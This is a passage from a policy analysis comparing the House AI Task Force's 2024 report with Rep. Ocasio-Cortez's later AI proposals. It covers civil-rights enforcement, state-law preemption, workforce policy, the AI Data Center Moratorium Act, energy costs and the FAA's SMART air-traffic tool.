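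Yvette Clarke joined the Task Force hoping to build support for her Algorithmic Accountability Act, she told Axios (2024). Afterward she said it was reassuring to see civil rights "included and acknowledged", but the report was "not a complete summation of my priorities", according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke. In December 2025 she and other Democrats reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee had endorsed. She said in TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025) that Black Americans applying for loans or jobs need to know that biased algorithms won't turn them away.

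The critics have the better argument where no regulator provides oversight, as with local police. Garvie estimated in 2019 that at least a quarter of the country's 18,000 law enforcement agencies had access to facial recognition, and no federal agency supervises their daily work. The chapter's examples include wrongful arrests, which its preferred method does the least to address.

### Enforcement after the change of president

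Enforcement by agencies also depends on who runs them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). Under that doctrine, a practice that harms one group much more than others can be illegal without proof that anyone meant to discriminate, unless there is a good enough reason for it. The doctrine is especially important for AI because a model has no intentions, and a company that uses a biased model may not know about the bias.

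The order undercut the 2023 pledge on the kind of case that biased software is most likely to produce, though it did not repeal any civil rights statute. Agencies can still pursue cases of deliberate discrimination, and people can still bring their own lawsuits where the law allows. The Task Force's members had worried about what the courts might do to the agencies, but little more than four months after the report came out, the White House's opposition to this work was the larger problem.

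### The fight over state laws

As federal enforcement weakened, state laws mattered more. The Task Force had recommended only a study of federal preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wanted Congress to limit state regulation, complained that the report "completely punts" on the issue. The ACLU wanted states to keep the power to go further than federal law.

In May 2025, without waiting for a study, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

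Obernolte had defended the moratorium on state AI laws in the Energy and Commerce Committee, pointing to the more than a thousand AI bills pending in state legislatures, and he voted for the House bill. His position went well beyond the report of the task force he had chaired, although the report did describe a temporary bar on state action as one option. Ocasio-Cortez and Lieu voted against the bill. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on preemption, since the bill also cut taxes and Medicaid, and every Democrat who voted opposed it.

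Trump returned to the issue in an executive order of 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override many of them. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

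The DEFIANCE Act is better evidence of Ocasio-Cortez's approach than her vote on the tax bill. It sets a federal minimum and lets states offer equal or greater protection, and Lieu co-sponsored the 2024 version. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, recommended the same arrangement for facial recognition at the 2019 hearing. Supporting it in this bill doesn't commit Ocasio-Cortez or Lieu to it for every use of AI, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws.

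## Labor: worker protections, lost jobs and the data center bill

In March 2019, an audience member at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, asked Ocasio-Cortez about machines taking people's jobs. She replied that nobody should be "haunted by the specter of being automated out of work", according to Engadget's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez believes we should be excited about automated jobs* (2019). She said people dreaded automation because society leaves anyone without a job "to die". If the government distributed the wealth that machines create, she said, people could welcome the end of jobs like toll collecting and have more time for study, art and invention.

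Her one example of how to distribute the new wealth was a tax on robots, an idea of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. She said that he had proposed a 90% rate and that this really meant taxing corporations at 90%. RealClearPolicy's *AOC Says 'We Should Be Excited About Automation'* (2019) noted that Gates had discussed a tax on robots that replace workers, but in 2017 he had suggested taxing a robot at about the level of the worker it replaced. That would roughly make up the revenue the government loses when someone loses a job, while a 90% tax would leave companies little reason to automate, and so little new wealth to share.

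She also said in Austin the problem was partly one of "automating injustice", according to Mediaite's *AOC Says People Should Be Excited to Lose Their Jobs*. She used nearly the same phrase about facial recognition ten months later. But her answer on jobs was mostly about money and did not cover how employers use software to manage the workers they keep.

These remarks are old evidence of what she thought while the Task Force was working. The AI items her office published in the second half of 2024 were about sexual deepfakes and don't show her views on labor.

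### What the workforce chapter recommends

The report's chapter on education and the workforce (pp. 87–110) describes much of what worries unions. In the background text, the members discussed job displacement and deskilling. Deskilling happens when software takes over the difficult part of a job and leaves the worker with tasks that need less skill and may pay less. The members also described employers using AI to hire, fire and monitor workers. They wrote that Congress should investigate legislation to make workplace AI more transparent.

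Little of this reached the formal conclusions. The chapter's five key findings are mainly about the spread of AI at work and the country's need for technical skills and AI literacy, and none concerns workers' rights. Most of the twelve recommendations are also about skills and education, such as teaching science and mathematics in schools, training teachers and opening more routes into AI jobs.

Two recommendations are closer to Ocasio-Cortez's concerns. In one, the members asked Congress to evaluate existing workforce programs, including retraining. The main federal program for dislocated workers (people laid off because a plant closes or their job disappears) had $1.095 billion and served 212,018 people. That is about $5,200 per person to cover job-search help, career advice and any training. It would not support many people through a long course without wages. An evaluation would not add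 places to these programs, but it could show whether the money helps people into better jobs, which Congress would want to know before spending more.

In the other, the members asked Congress to "monitor" how labor laws and AI adoption interact. They did not identify a gap in those laws or say what evidence should lead Congress to change them.

The members also wrote that the whole economy should share in the productivity gains from AI. This is very close to what Ocasio-Cortez said in Austin, and Republicans signed it. But the members recommended no mechanism for spreading the gains, such as a tax on automation, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions or a public fund that owned shares in AI companies.

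Her position and the chapter therefore overlap on the harm from lost jobs, but mostly in background text, which does not commit the members to anything. As a remedy, she wanted to redistribute the wealth from automation, while the members wanted workers to acquire skills that employers would pay for. Skills help workers compete for the jobs that remain, but redistribution would also help those who never find another job.

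None of the chapter's recommendations would bind an employer. Congress could follow the advice to monitor labor law without requiring companies to tell applicants that software had rejected them. Even the suggestion in the background text was only to investigate transparency legislation.

### Whether to monitor first

The case for waiting was reasonable in December 2024. Nobody knew how many jobs AI would eliminate, which ones, or how soon, and a law based on a wrong forecast might have protected the wrong people. Much of labor law also applies regardless of the tools an employer uses. A company that owes overtime still owes it if software draws up the schedule, and discrimination law covers automated hiring. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the report as a whole for closely matching its preference for sector-specific,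 risk-based rules.

The argument from uncertainty is about the number of jobs, however, and is much weaker for surveillance and automated firing, which the members described as things employers were already doing. In testimony to the House Education and Workforce Committee, Steffens described "algorithmic managers" that take decisions on hiring, scheduling, discipline and discharge away from human supervisors. Steffens called them "opaque systems that workers cannot meaningfully access or challenge" and warned that they are especially dangerous in healthcare, where a nurse may need to do tasks out of the assigned order to attend to a patient.

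Monitoring also depends on disclosure because, as with facial recognition, people who don't know that software was involved will rarely complain. A transparency law would supply the information needed for monitoring. On that reasoning, the law should come first, and the members should have recommended it rather than suggested investigating it.

Congress has done some monitoring since. On 3 February 2026, the same committee held a hearing on adopting AI at work. Dave Walton, a partner at the law firm Fisher & Phillips, testified that AI had gone from experiments to "mission-critical infrastructure" across American workplaces, and described how employers were managing the risks (Walton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*). If he was right about how far AI had spread, the case for waiting was much weaker than it had been fourteen months earlier.

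No union appears to have responded publicly to the report. Two respondents in Iyer and Hendrix's collection disagreed about what the report offered workers. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, was encouraged that the members had sought common ground on worker protections. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was glad to see them acknowledge "worker dislocation" but found few meaningful policies to address it. She listed workplaces among the places where companies can adopt AI with few legislative hurdles. Brennan's reading fits the workforce chapter better, because its recommendations contain no new protection for workers.

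Unions have since made their own demands. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) presents a letter led by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organized labor, with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The signers warned that without guardrails, employers' use of AI could jeopardize workers' rights and expose them to discrimination. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has accused technology companies of lobbying to release "unregulated and untested AI on workers". The signers and the AFL-CIO were not responding to the Task Force, but both want rules, whereas the Task Force had recommended monitoring.

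### The data center bill

On 25 March 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. The bill was far more drastic than anything in the report. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders said that Congress was "way behind" in understanding AI and should not leave decisions about the economy to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". He introduced the Senate version on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June.

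The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. Work already under way would also have to stop, but finished data centers could keep running. A site counts as an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks designed for at least 20 kilowatts each. These features are typical of AI hardware, but the second definition does not require a site to run AI, so it could cover a large scientific computing center.

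The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Data centers built afterward could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies, and affected communities could reject them.

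Three of the conditions are about workers. Congress would have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers. It would also have to ensure that the wealth AI companies generate is shared with the American people. New data centers would have to create union jobs with apprenticeships and at least the prevailing wage, the rate that workers in a trade usually earn in the area. Builders would also have to use project labor agreements, in which unions and contractors settle pay and conditions for a project in advance.

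The bill's condition on shared wealth follows directly from what she said in Austin in 2019, but its condition on job displacement is harder to reconcile with those remarks. She wanted people to be excited about machines doing their work, as long as everyone gained, whereas the bill calls for policies to keep AI from taking jobs even if the wealth is shared. She may have changed her mind about how fast jobs could disappear, or the language may have come from Sanders, who introduced his version first.

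The union-jobs condition would help the electricians and technicians who build and run data centers, but not an office worker whose employer replaced her with software. The bill also has no specific rule on workplace surveillance or automated hiring and firing, both of which the Task Force's members had at least described.

The bill would not give workers any new right on the day it took effect. The immediate duty would fall on companies that build data centers. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports that included data center workers' wages and benefits and the number of jobs created. Protecting workers against displacement would require another law. A later Congress could also end the halt with an ordinary statute that met none of the conditions, because one Congress cannot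 bind the next. The conditions are best understood as a bargaining position, with construction withheld until they are met.

Ocasio-Cortez justified the bill mostly by harms other than job losses. In her office's release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she cited surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. She blamed all three on the lack of federal AI law. The release mentions jobs in its summary of the conditions, but her statement does not.

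### Objections and prospects

Much of the bill's case on jobs rests on technology executives' predictions. Its opening findings quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, saying AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected most white-collar work to be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. The findings also cite Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. That is nearly three times the number of people the dislocated-worker program served, so Amazon alone could overwhelm the existing help if it carried out the plans as described.

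Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, supported the moratorium but criticized Sanders for repeating the industry's claims about how many jobs AI would destroy. Companies that sell AI have an interest in making it sound powerful. Marx thought Ocasio-Cortez was doing better because she was talking to experts on the technology. But her bill presents the same kind of prediction as a finding of Congress, which makes that contrast hard to sustain. A chief executive's prediction is weak evidence for a law, though the forecasts could still prove right.

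Halting construction is also an indirect way to protect jobs. Employers could keep replacing people with models that run in existing data centers, and better software could get more work out of the same machines. Meanwhile, construction workers would lose jobs at once. Supporters can answer that scarce computing power would slow AI adoption, and that Congress rarely passes large laws without a deadline or a crisis. But if Congress stayed deadlocked, a pause that both sponsors describe as temporary could last for years.

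Some of the conditions may be impossible to satisfy as written. Congress can tax layoffs or pay companies to keep staff, but it cannot easily "prevent" displacement by a technology that thousands of employers use in different ways. The bill also sets no threshold for acceptable displacement. An opponent could argue that this makes the moratorium permanent, but the vagueness could just as easily make the conditions weak, because Congress would decide for itself when a new law was good enough.

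To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI data center equipment, including chips and computers, to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws resembling the full list, and the United States would not have them either when the ban began. The ban would therefore cut off allies as well as rivals, and it would do less to restrain a country that could make its own chips.

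The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber when the two lawmakers announced it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee, where Republicans hold the majority. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) also considered the bill unlikely to pass, because the Trump administration wanted faster AI construction. But it reported that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Ocasio-Cortez now sits, said Congress should enact a national moratorium.

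Her House bill had nine cosponsors in June, all Democrats and none of them a former member of the Task Force. Former Task Force members from both parties have cosponsored her deepfake bill.

### The energy chapter

The report's energy chapter starts from the opposite premise, that AI needs more electricity and the country should supply it. One of its key findings is that "maintaining a sufficiently robust power grid is a necessity", which Brennan cited as a sign that the members put expansion first. They recommended more research on energy technology, better tracking of how much power data centers use, and attention to AI in plans to modernize the grid, but they did not recommend limits on construction.

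The members were closer to her on who should pay for that expansion. They advised that the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should bear most of its cost. If a utility spent $300 million on lines and substations for one data center and divided the bill equally among a million customers, each would pay $300 for equipment that mainly serves the data center. Under the members' principle, the data center would pay most of the $300 million.

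This is one of the few recommendations on her issues that could have binding effect. A regulator who followed it would have to change what data centers pay, and utilities must obey such orders. But it protects people as electricity customers rather than as workers.

Her condition is stricter than the members' principle, which deals with the cost of infrastructure, because hers would forbid any increase in consumers' bills. A data center that pays for its own lines can still raise other people's bills, since its added demand may push up the price of power across the region. To meet her condition, a company might have to build enough new generation to cover its own use.

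Ocasio-Cortez was on the Task Force when it unanimously adopted these recommendations, and eighteen months later she proposed to stop the construction they were meant to support. Her later proposal doesn't show that she objected to the energy chapter in 2024. Opposition to data centers had grown quickly by 2026. Marx cited polling in which more than 70% of Americans opposed building them near their communities, and some states and cities had already begun halting construction.

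### Consulting air traffic controllers

In October 2026, Ocasio-Cortez and five other Democrats led a letter about AI in air traffic control. One of the five, Don Beyer of Virginia, had also served on the Task Force. More than two dozen lawmakers signed the letter, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026).

On 21 September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a tool called SMART to help manage traffic at three airports around Washington. It planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days before expanding it nationwide. Ocasio-Cortez said the agency had acted without publishing a safety evaluation or "sufficiently consulting air traffic controllers and safety experts" (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026). Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, had defended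 the tool as "transformational" and said better tools would lead to better decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*).

The 9 October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), is mainly about safety, but several of its questions concern the people who have to use the tool. The lawmakers wrote that, according to several unnamed sources, frontline safety workers had learned of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. They asked what training the workers had received and whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. They also asked whether controllers could override the tool's recommendations. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when they are overworked, and the country is short of controllers.

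One of the lawmakers' questions was whether the FAA had met its existing duties to notify and bargain with its employees' unions before deploying SMART. This is close to what the Task Force meant when it advised Congress to monitor how AI and labor law interact. But the lawmakers sent their questions eighteen days after the FAA had started using the tool, which shows the limits of that advice.
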